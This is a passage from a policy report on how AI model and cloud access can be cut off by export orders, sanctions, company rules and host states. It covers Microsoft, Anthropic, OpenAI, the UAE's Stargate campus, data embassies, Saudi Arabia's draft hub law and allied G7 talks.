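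The customer was Indian and its supplier American, but the sanctions came from the EU. Neither India nor the United States had ordered this cut-off. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and apply to any business that others do wholly or partly there. Microsoft has Irish subsidiaries and large European operations, which may be why its lawyers were cautious. A hospital in Nairobi could lose access to a model in the same way if its supplier feared a penalty in another large market.

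Microsoft's quick reversal suggests that the sanctions did not clearly require the suspension. Microsoft may have cut Nayara off as a precaution and then looked for a lawful way to continue. Standard terms encourage suppliers to suspend first, because a wrongful suspension costs them little while a breach of sanctions can bring heavy fines. Nayara could change those incentives only by suing in its own country, where Microsoft also had a business to protect.

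### The Israeli military unit

Microsoft made its third cut-off to enforce its own rules. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the material was in the Netherlands.

In May, Microsoft had published a review that found no evidence that the Israeli military used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, Microsoft ordered another review with outside lawyers. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of AI services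 and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith also said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which its standard terms forbid.

Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal messages and contracts. Those records gave it more information than Anthropic had with the Pentagon, but Microsoft still needed journalists to tell it what the storage was for.

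No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group of current and former Microsoft workers, complained that the company had disabled only a small part of what it sold to the Israeli military. An Israeli official told reporters that the decision did no operational damage. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the EU within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, Microsoft's withdrawal did not stop the surveillance.

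Smith also said that the decision did not affect Microsoft's work protecting Israel's cybersecurity. A supplier that can switch off services individually has much better options than keeping or dropping the whole customer. Microsoft took this selective approach here, when no government was pressing it to act quickly, whereas Nayara lost its email and meeting services together.

### What Microsoft promised Europe

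On 30 April 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft promised to use every legal means available, including going to court, to contest any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

Microsoft also planned for losing such a case. It would name European partners that could keep services running. It would also store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use that code if they needed it. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres.

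If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop serving the French government, Microsoft would sue, but it would have to obey in the meantime unless a judge suspended the order. American judges are reluctant to suspend orders when the government cites national security. The D.C. Circuit, for example, refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Microsoft's promise to litigate is most useful against an order with a weak legal basis. If the order is valid, Microsoft would eventually lose, and by then the French government may have gone without the service for months.

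The Swiss code might then become useful, but to run the service the partners would also need data centres, engineers who know the system, the customers' data and the keys that protect it. Microsoft's subsidiaries own or rent most of its European data centres, and the American government could order the parent company not to let the partners use them. Security updates would also stop. A partner might keep essential services going if it had rehearsed the transfer and already held the data, but it would have little chance with only a right to open the repository.

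US export rules can still apply to the code kept in Switzerland because it is American software, and a sanctions order could forbid Microsoft to help its partners any further. A European partner might defy the order, especially if its own government asked it to, but it would then risk American penalties and the loss of other American suppliers. The backup would still improve Europe's position, because the partners would already have a copy when the order arrived.

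Microsoft's commitments offer much less protection for hosted AI models. Microsoft promised to store its own code, but Claude's weights belong to Anthropic, so a partner could rebuild Microsoft's whole platform in France and still be unable to run Claude. The commitments also might not apply to a case like the one in June, when the order went to Anthropic rather than Microsoft. Sanctions on a single person, such as Khan, might fall outside the promise for the same reason.

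### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Lists of supported countries normally apply to where a customer is located, so a Chinese company could get around one by buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by refusing to serve any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country, wherever the customer itself operates. A German carmaker that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese parent would lose access, although Germany is a supported country.

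Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and subsidiaries abroad find it hard to resist such pressure. The company also feared that these customers would use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Two months later, Trae, a coding tool from TikTok's owner ByteDance, stopped offering Claude.

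Anthropic made its own foreign-policy judgement, rather than carrying out a government order, and applied it through its terms of service. The cost to Anthropic makes its security reasons more credible, although the rule also kept potential competitors from using the model. A fixed ownership threshold gives customers some certainty, but it treats a company that has never done anything suspicious like one that has. It also excludes a European firm whose shareholders sell to a Chinese buyer, even if the firm's use of Claude stays the same.

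To apply the rule, Anthropic has to know who owns its customers. Its terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A change of ownership also started the dispute over Cursor, a popular program for writing software with AI. Cursor offers models from several developers. In mid-August 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. SpaceX had already absorbed Musk's AI developer xAI, a competitor of OpenAI.

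On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed a shutoff on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). OpenAI also immediately stopped providing new models, so Cursor's users could not expect OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra.

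OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. According to Engadget, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's answers to train its own models. OpenAI's complaint was more specific than any Anthropic had against most of the companies its ownership rule excluded. But OpenAI was also cutting off a product that now belonged to a competitor, and Musk had recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI. The contract did not require OpenAI to show which motive had mattered most.

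Users could still have reached OpenAI's models by entering their own OpenAI key in Cursor, which would have sent their requests directly to the company (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, 2026). They would have paid OpenAI separately, and the key would not have worked for autocompletion or background agents. They could also have installed OpenAI's own coding tool inside Cursor or switched to Claude. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at about 5 per cent, which Engadget reports as a share of customers and Tom's Guide as a share of model traffic. On either measure, Cursor could survive the loss. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor.

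The shutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their answers. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

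OpenAI has not explained what the new protections are or why they satisfied it. Clubic relays guesses from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public and that SpaceX would like it as a data-centre customer. Neither guess has been confirmed. The outcome suggests that the August notice worked as a bargaining move, whether or not OpenAI intended it as one. The long notice gave both companies time to negotiate while Cursor's users kept the existing models.

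Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If SpaceX stopped providing it, Anthropic's terms would let the company suspend any customer whose service depended on that computing power.

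## Models hosted on foreign soil: the United States, the Emirates and data embassies

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, users lost access whichever country their data centre was in. Governments still compete to host data centres, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one of the largest with American partners.

Hosting a model gives local users slightly faster answers and lets their data stay in the country. It also gives the host state's courts and regulators power over the building, and puts advanced chips on its soil that could run a different model if the first became unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski count control over inference, the running of a finished model, among the forms of sovereignty that smaller states can realistically achieve, unlike training frontier models at the leaders' pace. But a state has that control only if it decides what runs on the machines,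 and when a foreign company runs a closed model there, the company makes that decision.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the same week that BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the UAE's chip imports. The US and UAE governments announced an AI partnership and a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts (GW) of power.

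The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) distinguishes between two projects that people often confuse. The UAE–US AI Campus is the master plan, covering about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster, is its first phase, and the later phases are still only plans.

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, is building Stargate UAE through its data-centre company, Khazna. Under the plan announced in May 2025, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, Nvidia will supply the chips, and Cisco will provide networking and security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. The companies have not fully disclosed who owns the buildings and chips or who holds the customer contracts.

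In January, the UAE's AI minister said the 5 GW Stargate UAE project would cost more than $30 billion, about 50% more than the first estimate (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). A single gigawatt of AI computing costs tens of billions of dollars including chips, so the minister's figure can hardly cover the whole project.

Construction has moved quickly. In February the contractor ALEC said it had erected the structures for the first 200 megawatts (MW) and was installing mechanical and electrical equipment (Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). The first advanced chips had reached the UAE by May, according to its ambassador in Washington (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). By August Khazna had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and was fitting them out. Its chief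 commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said it would hand over capacity to customers this year (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

Jasmin had an interest in reassuring those customers, and some of the reports conflict. Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) cites officials who put the first phase at 500 MW, while most sources put it at 200 MW. In late October, The National still reported that the first 200 MW was due before the end of the year, but called the state of the work unclear. For December 2026, public reports support at most two buildings at or near completion, about 4 per cent of the planned campus.

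The rest may differ from the original plan. Iran hit two of Amazon's Emirati data centres in March, and a month later its military threatened Stargate in a video, according to The National. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defences and duplicate power and cooling. So a hostile third state can also end access to a hosted model, without any legal power over it. Spreading the computers out makes the service harder to bomb, but an American export order would still cover all the sites.

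### What the two governments have published

The public terms of the partnership are broad. American companies are to operate data centres on the campus and sell cloud services from it. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to prevent diversion of American technology, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. It has since signed the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led statement on AI supply chains. Reuters reported in 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies, but neither government published such an agreement.

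Exports of advanced chips to the UAE have required an American licence since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements, and licence files are generally confidential under American law. The requirements may resemble those of a programme that BIS set up in 2024 for trusted foreign data centres, under which applicants had to describe their customers and their physical and digital security, report regularly, and let American officials inspect the site.

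Neither government has published any terms on suspension. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the United States must give notice or consult the UAE before it stops the service, whether Emirati ministries would keep access while others lost it, or what would happen to chips already installed. They also cannot tell whether the UAE has promised to keep supplying power during a dispute. The confidential texts may settle these questions, or the negotiators may have left them open.

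Emirati users got no visible benefit from their government's status as a partner under the June 2026 order. Lutnick's letter covered every destination, including the UAE, and Anthropic described the organisations he exempted two weeks later as American.

### What each government can stop

The United States can act on the chips, the model and the companies. Under § 750.8 of the export regulations, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. Suspending or revoking a licence would halt new shipments but leave the installed chips in place. If G42 then used those chips in breach of its licence, the regulations would forbid anyone who knew of the breach from servicing them. Parts fail all the time in a cluster this size, so without repairs and software updates the cluster would lose capacity and become less secure over the following months.

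An order about the model would work much faster. Hosting a model abroad also gives the home state a stronger legal basis to act, because OpenAI has to export its weights to Abu Dhabi before it can run them there. BIS would probably need to issue another is-informed letter to require a licence for that export. Running a copy already there would be harder to classify as an export. Even so, OpenAI would need a licence to send the next version, and it would be unlikely to keep the old one running against its own government's wishes.

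OpenAI and Oracle have to obey American orders wherever their servers are. To comply, they could withdraw their engineers, stop updating the software or refuse to route requests to the campus. Emirati law might forbid some of these steps, but the companies would probably follow the American order, as in the Cape Town example.

The UAE's strongest means of withdrawing access to a hosted model is its control of electricity. At full load, the campus's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much power as all the country's data centres do today, according to The National, and the full campus would add a quarter to national consumption. State-backed companies plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together. One project combines solar panels and batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a new 1 GW gas plant will serve data centres specifically. The UAE does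 not yet let companies sign their own contracts with power producers, so an operator that fell out with the government could not simply buy power from someone else, and its backup generators would run only until their fuel ran out.

The government could also withdraw permits, obtain a court order, refuse visas to American engineers, disconnect the cables or post police at the gate. Any of these would stop the service from Abu Dhabi but not the model elsewhere, and the developer could send requests to data centres in other countries if it had capacity there. The UAE's ambassador says the new campus could serve roughly half the world's population. If the Nairobi hospital's supplier moved its requests there from Cape Town, an Emirati shutdown might slow the hospital's service for a while, but an American order could end it wherever the model was hosted.

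Either government can therefore end the service in Abu Dhabi without the other's consent. Under a co-signed exit, both would have to agree before access ended.

Abu Dhabi and Washington are restrained mostly by what they would lose. Abu Dhabi would lose the income from an expensive campus and its reputation as a safe place to build. Washington would put at risk Emirati investment in the United States, to which the ambassador says $1.4 trillion has been committed over a decade. He also said that the UAE was "not hedging" on American technology, which leaves it more exposed. On 2 November the state oil company ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI announced that ADNOC would use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). The platform is meant to cut the time needed to draft some field plans from months to hours.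 If Washington ordered a suspension, ADNOC could lose the platform even with the computers running it a short drive away.

The UAE has domestic models to fall back on. ADNOC already uses ENERGYai, which it developed with the company AIQ around a 70-billion-parameter language model. Cabral names two other Emirati models, Jais and K2 Think. If the American operators left, the chips on the campus could run these or a foreign open-weight model, provided the licence conditions allowed it, though the results would probably be weaker.

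### Why the building does not come with the weights

If Emirati police took over the campus, they would have the chips and the disks that store OpenAI's weights. A careful developer can set up the system so that having both is not enough to run the model.

The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a server elsewhere, perhaps in another country. When a machine in the data centre starts up, it sends that server a signed report on its hardware and software, a step called remote attestation. If the report matches what the developer expects, the server releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside a protected part of its memory that even the data centre's technicians cannot normally read. This memory is erased when the power goes off, so the machine must request the key again to restart the model, and the developer can then refuse. If police cut the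 power on their way in, they could still seize the valuable chips, but they would not be able to read the disks.

In 2024, when Microsoft was planning to bring its technology to the UAE with G42, its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that nobody could yet keep a model's weights encrypted while the model was using them. Microsoft was considering a locked area within the data centre instead. Nvidia's recent chips can protect data in use, but OpenAI has not said publicly how it will guard its weights in Abu Dhabi.

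The protection is also weaker against someone who controls the building for years than against a sudden raid. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys using a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. With those keys, they could forge the reports on which attestation depends. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a host state can obtain, and chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. A host that wanted the model's weights would do better to copy them secretly before a dispute than to seize the building during one.

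A stolen copy would be more useful in Abu Dhabi than in most places because the chips to run it would already be there. But the model would never improve, and the UAE could expect no more American chips. OpenAI might also keep its strongest models off the campus, in which case Emirati users would reach them through servers abroad.

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Governments have already written rules for computers that belong to one state but are located in another. Estonia runs most of its public services online and wanted a copy of its essential data abroad in case of an attack or occupation. It keeps the copy in Luxembourg in a data embassy, which is a data centre, or part of one, where a foreign state's data has legal protection from the host. Monaco opened its own data embassy there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

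Despite its name, Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to the agreement that set it up, according to the Luxembourg government's memorandum in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), the bill to approve that agreement. Laura Kask, who worked on the project, says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first country to test in court whether the convention covered a data centre. The two countries' prime ministers instead signed a separate agreement on 20 June 2017.

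Article 3 makes the premises inviolable, so no Luxembourg official, including a judge or a police officer, may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. Luxembourg may presume that approval in a fire or other emergency that requires immediate protective action. Estonia's equipment and licences are immune from legal process, and its data counts as state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Luxembourg also may not restrict the site's communications, and if they fail because of an event beyond either state's control, it must give the site the same priority it gives diplomatic missions. A host that kept all these promises could not easily cut the site off by legal or technical means.

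Under Article 10, either state can nevertheless end the agreement alone by giving 24 months' written notice, without stating reasons. Amending the agreement requires both states' consent, so Luxembourg could end it more easily than change one clause. Either state can take a dispute over the agreement's meaning to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Neither can block the case by refusing to name an arbitrator, because the president of the International Court of Justice can make any appointments still missing after three months.

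After the agreement is terminated, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot tell who that is, it must protect the data and equipment as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can receive them. This could matter a great deal if an occupier set up a rival government in Tallinn and asked for the servers.

Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg has a two-year notice period, whereas Fable 5 disappeared within five hours. But Estonia depends on its own data and equipment, so it mainly needs protection from its host. In Abu Dhabi, the host depends on a model that the guest controls. The same agreement there would protect OpenAI's weights from the Emirati police, but it would do little for Emirati users if Washington ordered a suspension. To help them, the guest would have to promise to keep the service running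 during the notice period.

Estonia would have the same problem if it wanted an American model in its data embassy. Luxembourg could not seize the server, but the developer could refuse the key or the next update. An open-weight model would be much safer, because Estonia would hold a complete copy under the same protection as its other data.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia wants to offer foreign-controlled computing to many customers under one law. Its communications regulator, CST (2025), consulted the public on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The draft defines three kinds of hub, each with a different mix of foreign and Saudi control.

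A private hub, the type closest to Estonia's data embassy, is for a foreign government's exclusive use, and a bilateral agreement sets its immunities. In an extended hub, an approved company hosts data and services under the law of a foreign state, which signs a bilateral agreement and is responsible for the company's compliance. A virtual hub requires no bilateral agreement. A service provider stores each customer's content under the law of a foreign state where the customer lives or is incorporated, and that state's courts have jurisdiction over the content (Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*).

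According to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, Saudi officials could enter a private hub only for a critical threat such as a fire or a national emergency, and the kingdom would promise in the bilateral agreement to safeguard connectivity and resources. That promise would cover electricity and cables, which are the easiest means for a host to stop a service and which the Estonian agreement deals with less directly. But a "national emergency" is a much wider ground for entry than a danger that needs immediate protective measures, and the host would probably be the one to declare it.

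The Saudi Council of Ministers (the cabinet) or its delegate could end any agreement or approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest state ended. It would not need the guest state's consent, and the law firms' summaries mention no minimum notice period.

The guest gets time after termination to move its data. According to Pinsent Masons, this period is 120 days for all hubs, or longer if the termination notice sets a longer one. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) applies the 120 days only to virtual hubs and reports that bilateral agreements would set the period for the other two types. The second reading is more likely, because it follows the draft article by article and Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* also reports that the period depends on the type of hub.

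| | Estonia–Luxembourg agreement | Saudi draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | Either state | The Saudi Council of Ministers or its delegate; a guest's right to leave would depend on its agreement |
| Must the other side consent? | No | No |
| Grounds | None needed | Safety, national security and sovereignty, or the end of diplomatic relations |
| Time allowed | 24 months before termination | 120 days after termination for virtual hubs; as agreed for the others |
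| Data and equipment | Luxembourg hands them only to Estonia's representative | The guest or customer has time to move its data |

It is unclear whether the draft has become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says that it has not been enacted. MCIT's *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers*, an August 2026 brochure from the Saudi communications ministry, tells investors that the hubs are available under "the new Global AI Hub Law", but a sales brochure is weak evidence that the law has been enacted. The brochure also promises governments "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity", which is hard to reconcile with the cabinet's power under the draft to end the arrangement.

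An American developer might like an extended hub because American law would apply to its model in Riyadh. Saudi users, however, would lose one possible protection against a cut-off. If the US government ordered the developer to suspend the model, it would have less reason to worry about a conflicting duty under Saudi law.

The Nairobi hospital could also become the customer of a virtual hub. Its patients' records would then fall under Kenyan law, even on a server in Riyadh, although Saudi Arabia could intervene if it reasonably considered that hosting them might harm the kingdom or another state. The hospital would not get the same protection for the model that summarises those records, because the draft applies a customer's home law to the content that the customer stores or processes, and the weights belong to the developer.

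## Talks on shared rules among allies since June 2026

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after Lutnick's letter cut off foreign users. The order barred citizens of every G7 country except the United States from using Fable 5. Some delegates from the other six countries sought an exemption, and France later proposed a joint body to test frontier models. Allied governments had issued several statements on AI by early December, but none of the published texts requires the United States to warn or consult an ally before ordering another cut-off.

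### Reactions to the June order

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters in Ireland on his way to the summit that the order showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Canada can diversify without American permission, and earlier in June it had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. But it needs Washington's cooperation for unhindered access to Claude or ChatGPT.

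The European Commission had also published its plans for technological sovereignty before the order, so the episode strengthened a worry that Europeans already had. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that losing access to advanced models could put Europe or Canada in "an extremely vulnerable position".

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, appealed to American self-interest, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters story reprinted by Japan Today. This overstates the point, because a buyer with no equally good alternative may accept the risk. The Emirati oil company ADNOC adopted OpenAI's platform less than five months later. But a buyer who accepts the risk may still pay for a second supplier, which costs American companies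 some business.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was more conciliatory. At a working lunch, she told the leaders and AI executives that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems were interconnected. She also praised American efforts to make developers release powerful models responsibly. At the same lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged governments not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". According to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto, this was the first working session in which AI company founders and chief executives joined G7 leaders, and its subjects included access to frontier models.

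### The idea of trusted partners

The *Financial Times* first reported that the G7 was discussing a way for "trusted partners" to keep using American frontier models. The fullest account is *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), a Reuters story of 16 June that relies on three unnamed diplomats. One said several delegates had discussed the idea with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Another said the partners could be countries or companies, and the third said no statement on the subject was expected the next day.

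The story does not name the government that first proposed the scheme. According to the story, Europeans wanted one because no European bank had Mythos, which security experts thought could help attackers break into banks' systems. The EU wanted access to study what the model could do.

On 17 June Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks. That day's Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, covered both the leaders' joint statement and the trusted-partner talks. The report says only that the leaders were discussing the trusted-partner scheme, not that they had adopted it.

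Even if adopted, the scheme the diplomats described would have exempted allies from an American order without giving them a part in making one. Public reports do not say who would have chosen the partners, how long their status would have lasted or whether a rejected applicant could have appealed. If the partners had been countries, a hospital in Lyon might have kept access to its model because France was on the list. If they had been companies, the hospital would have had to qualify itself or buy through a company that did. A hospital in Nairobi would have found this harder either way, since Kenya is not a G7 member, although its president attended the summit as a guest.

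According to Anthropic, Lutnick's exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations. He lifted the controls four days later, so allied users regained access to Fable 5 without a G7 scheme, and their governments lost their most urgent reason to negotiate one. No G7 text published since then has created such a scheme.

### What the leaders' text says

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), on the world economy, covers frontier AI in one paragraph. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph does not mention trusted partners, access or the June order.

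The same statement also calls on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", in a paragraph about energy, fertiliser and other agricultural supplies. Kenya, Egypt and South Korea supported the text as partner countries. If Washington cut off a model again, the line would give them only a weak argument, because of that context and because the United States would deny that a security measure is arbitrary.

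Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, described a "platform for discussion and cooperation" on which a number of democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. He said that "this is exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would finalise the work in September. He also listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals. None was about access to AI, and none of their titles mentioned the platform.

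Macron's account is the main public evidence of that agreement. The leaders may well have agreed on it in conversation, but officials can easily reinterpret a spoken agreement once they start drafting. Macron's stated purpose, which was close to Washington's, was to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity. He argued that democracies should do this together.

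### Washington declines a joint group

France had started working on shared rules before the Évian summit. In a declaration dated 29 May, two weeks before Lutnick's letter, the G7's digital ministers promised to begin discussions under the French presidency with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and with an international network of bodies that evaluate AI. The June order made the subject more urgent, but France's proposal was still more about evaluation than access.

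France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held ministerial meetings in September and October. She asked the other governments to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She later told the French Senate that the United States wanted to follow its own approach and would not join a statement with the other six. She said it had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relays this account from Politico Europe.

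After the ministers' online meeting on 20 October, France published a summary in its own name as president of the G7. According to UA.News, the summary listed three ideas to consider: closer coordination in identifying risks, the sharing of incident data and a separate high-level group. A presidency can publish such a summary without the other members' approval, so it commits none of them. It also doesn't show which parts the other five governments would have signed without the United States.

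A White House official told Politico anonymously that the French proposal was a vaguely defined framework that might create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, an American body meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models. (Trump began using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in September and told federal agencies to do the same.)

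The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because the public descriptions do not specify which models the group would test, whether it would test them before release or what would happen if members disagreed about a result. The complaint about bureaucracy matched a broader American position. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, the United States pressed other governments not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Rozen, in *Les États-Unis vont plaider en faveur d'une réglementation non interventionniste*. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, told the meeting that governments should not treat every emerging technology as an unprecedented problem (Rozen and Whittington, in *Les États-Unis prônent une approche non interventionniste en matière de réglementation*). But a group can test models and share findings without having any power to regulate them.

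The United States does not object in principle to sharing information about incidents. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism through which the two countries would notify each other of serious AI incidents. The mechanism was not yet working in mid-November, when Bessent said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA (2026). The United States was exploring with its main rival some of what it had declined to do in a group with its allies. It may prefer bilateral deals, which it can shape more easily and leave without facing six other members. Secrecy may have been another obstacle to the French plan, since the test that decides which American models count as "covered" is classified.

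If France's proposed group had existed in June, Lutnick could still have sent his letter, because nothing in the public proposal required members to consult each other before restricting a model. But French and British testers might have examined Fable 5. Allied governments would then have had their own view of the jailbreak, instead of choosing between Anthropic's account and what American officials told the press. If they had found the danger minor, the US government would have been under more pressure to explain its decision. They might also have found the danger serious and restricted the model in their own countries.

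France planned to return to the talks in December, shortly before its G7 presidency ends. The United States is next in the usual rotation and would then set the agenda. Le Hénanff said France would also pursue the idea within Europe, using its national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, and the computer science institute Inria. A European group would have some legal power, because the Commission can already demand access to evaluate a model sold in the EU, but the group would have no influence over a US government order.

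### The Five Eyes statement

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June, the five countries' cyber agencies jointly warned that AI would soon make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more damaging, and that the threat was "months away, not years", according to The Daily Aus' *Five nations have issued a joint warning on advanced AI*. Their home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August and issued a statement that mentions access.

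*Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026) commits the five countries to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models", to support secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. The ministers do not say who should receive access or how quickly. Because the commitment is about working with industry, they may have had in mind early access for government agencies and companies that defend networks. An ordinary Australian business that lost access to Fable 5 could hardly rely on the commitment.

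Another passage could lead to more restrictions. The ministers discussed which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny" and compared lessons from national AI emergency exercises. If the five agreed on those characteristics, developers could better predict which models were likely to attract an order. Allies would also find it harder to object to a cut-off based on criteria they had helped to write.

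The UK government published the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) as a policy paper, and nothing in its text suggests it is binding. The ministers who met in Sydney were also not the officials who control exports. The Commerce Department controls US exports, and it acted alone in June. If access is cut off again, Australia could still embarrass the US government by quoting the communiqué's words "timely access", which it could not have done in June.

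### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to software. Its founding declaration of December 2025 encourages partnerships in many areas, including "frontier foundation models" (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025), but does not commit anyone to providing a model.

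On 25 June 2026, at a summit in Washington, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The signatories accepted, at least politically, that they should regulate AI lightly. Fable 5 was still offline that day, and an American regulation kept the signatories' citizens from using two American models.

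Ten governments went further on 15 November by signing the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later, according to A News, which cites the *Financial Times*. Canada and France, the two governments that had argued most publicly for access, were not among the ten. Canada is not a member of Pax Silica, and critics have raised both its omission and the initiative's lack of binding rules (Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*). The National's June list of members includes the EU but not France.

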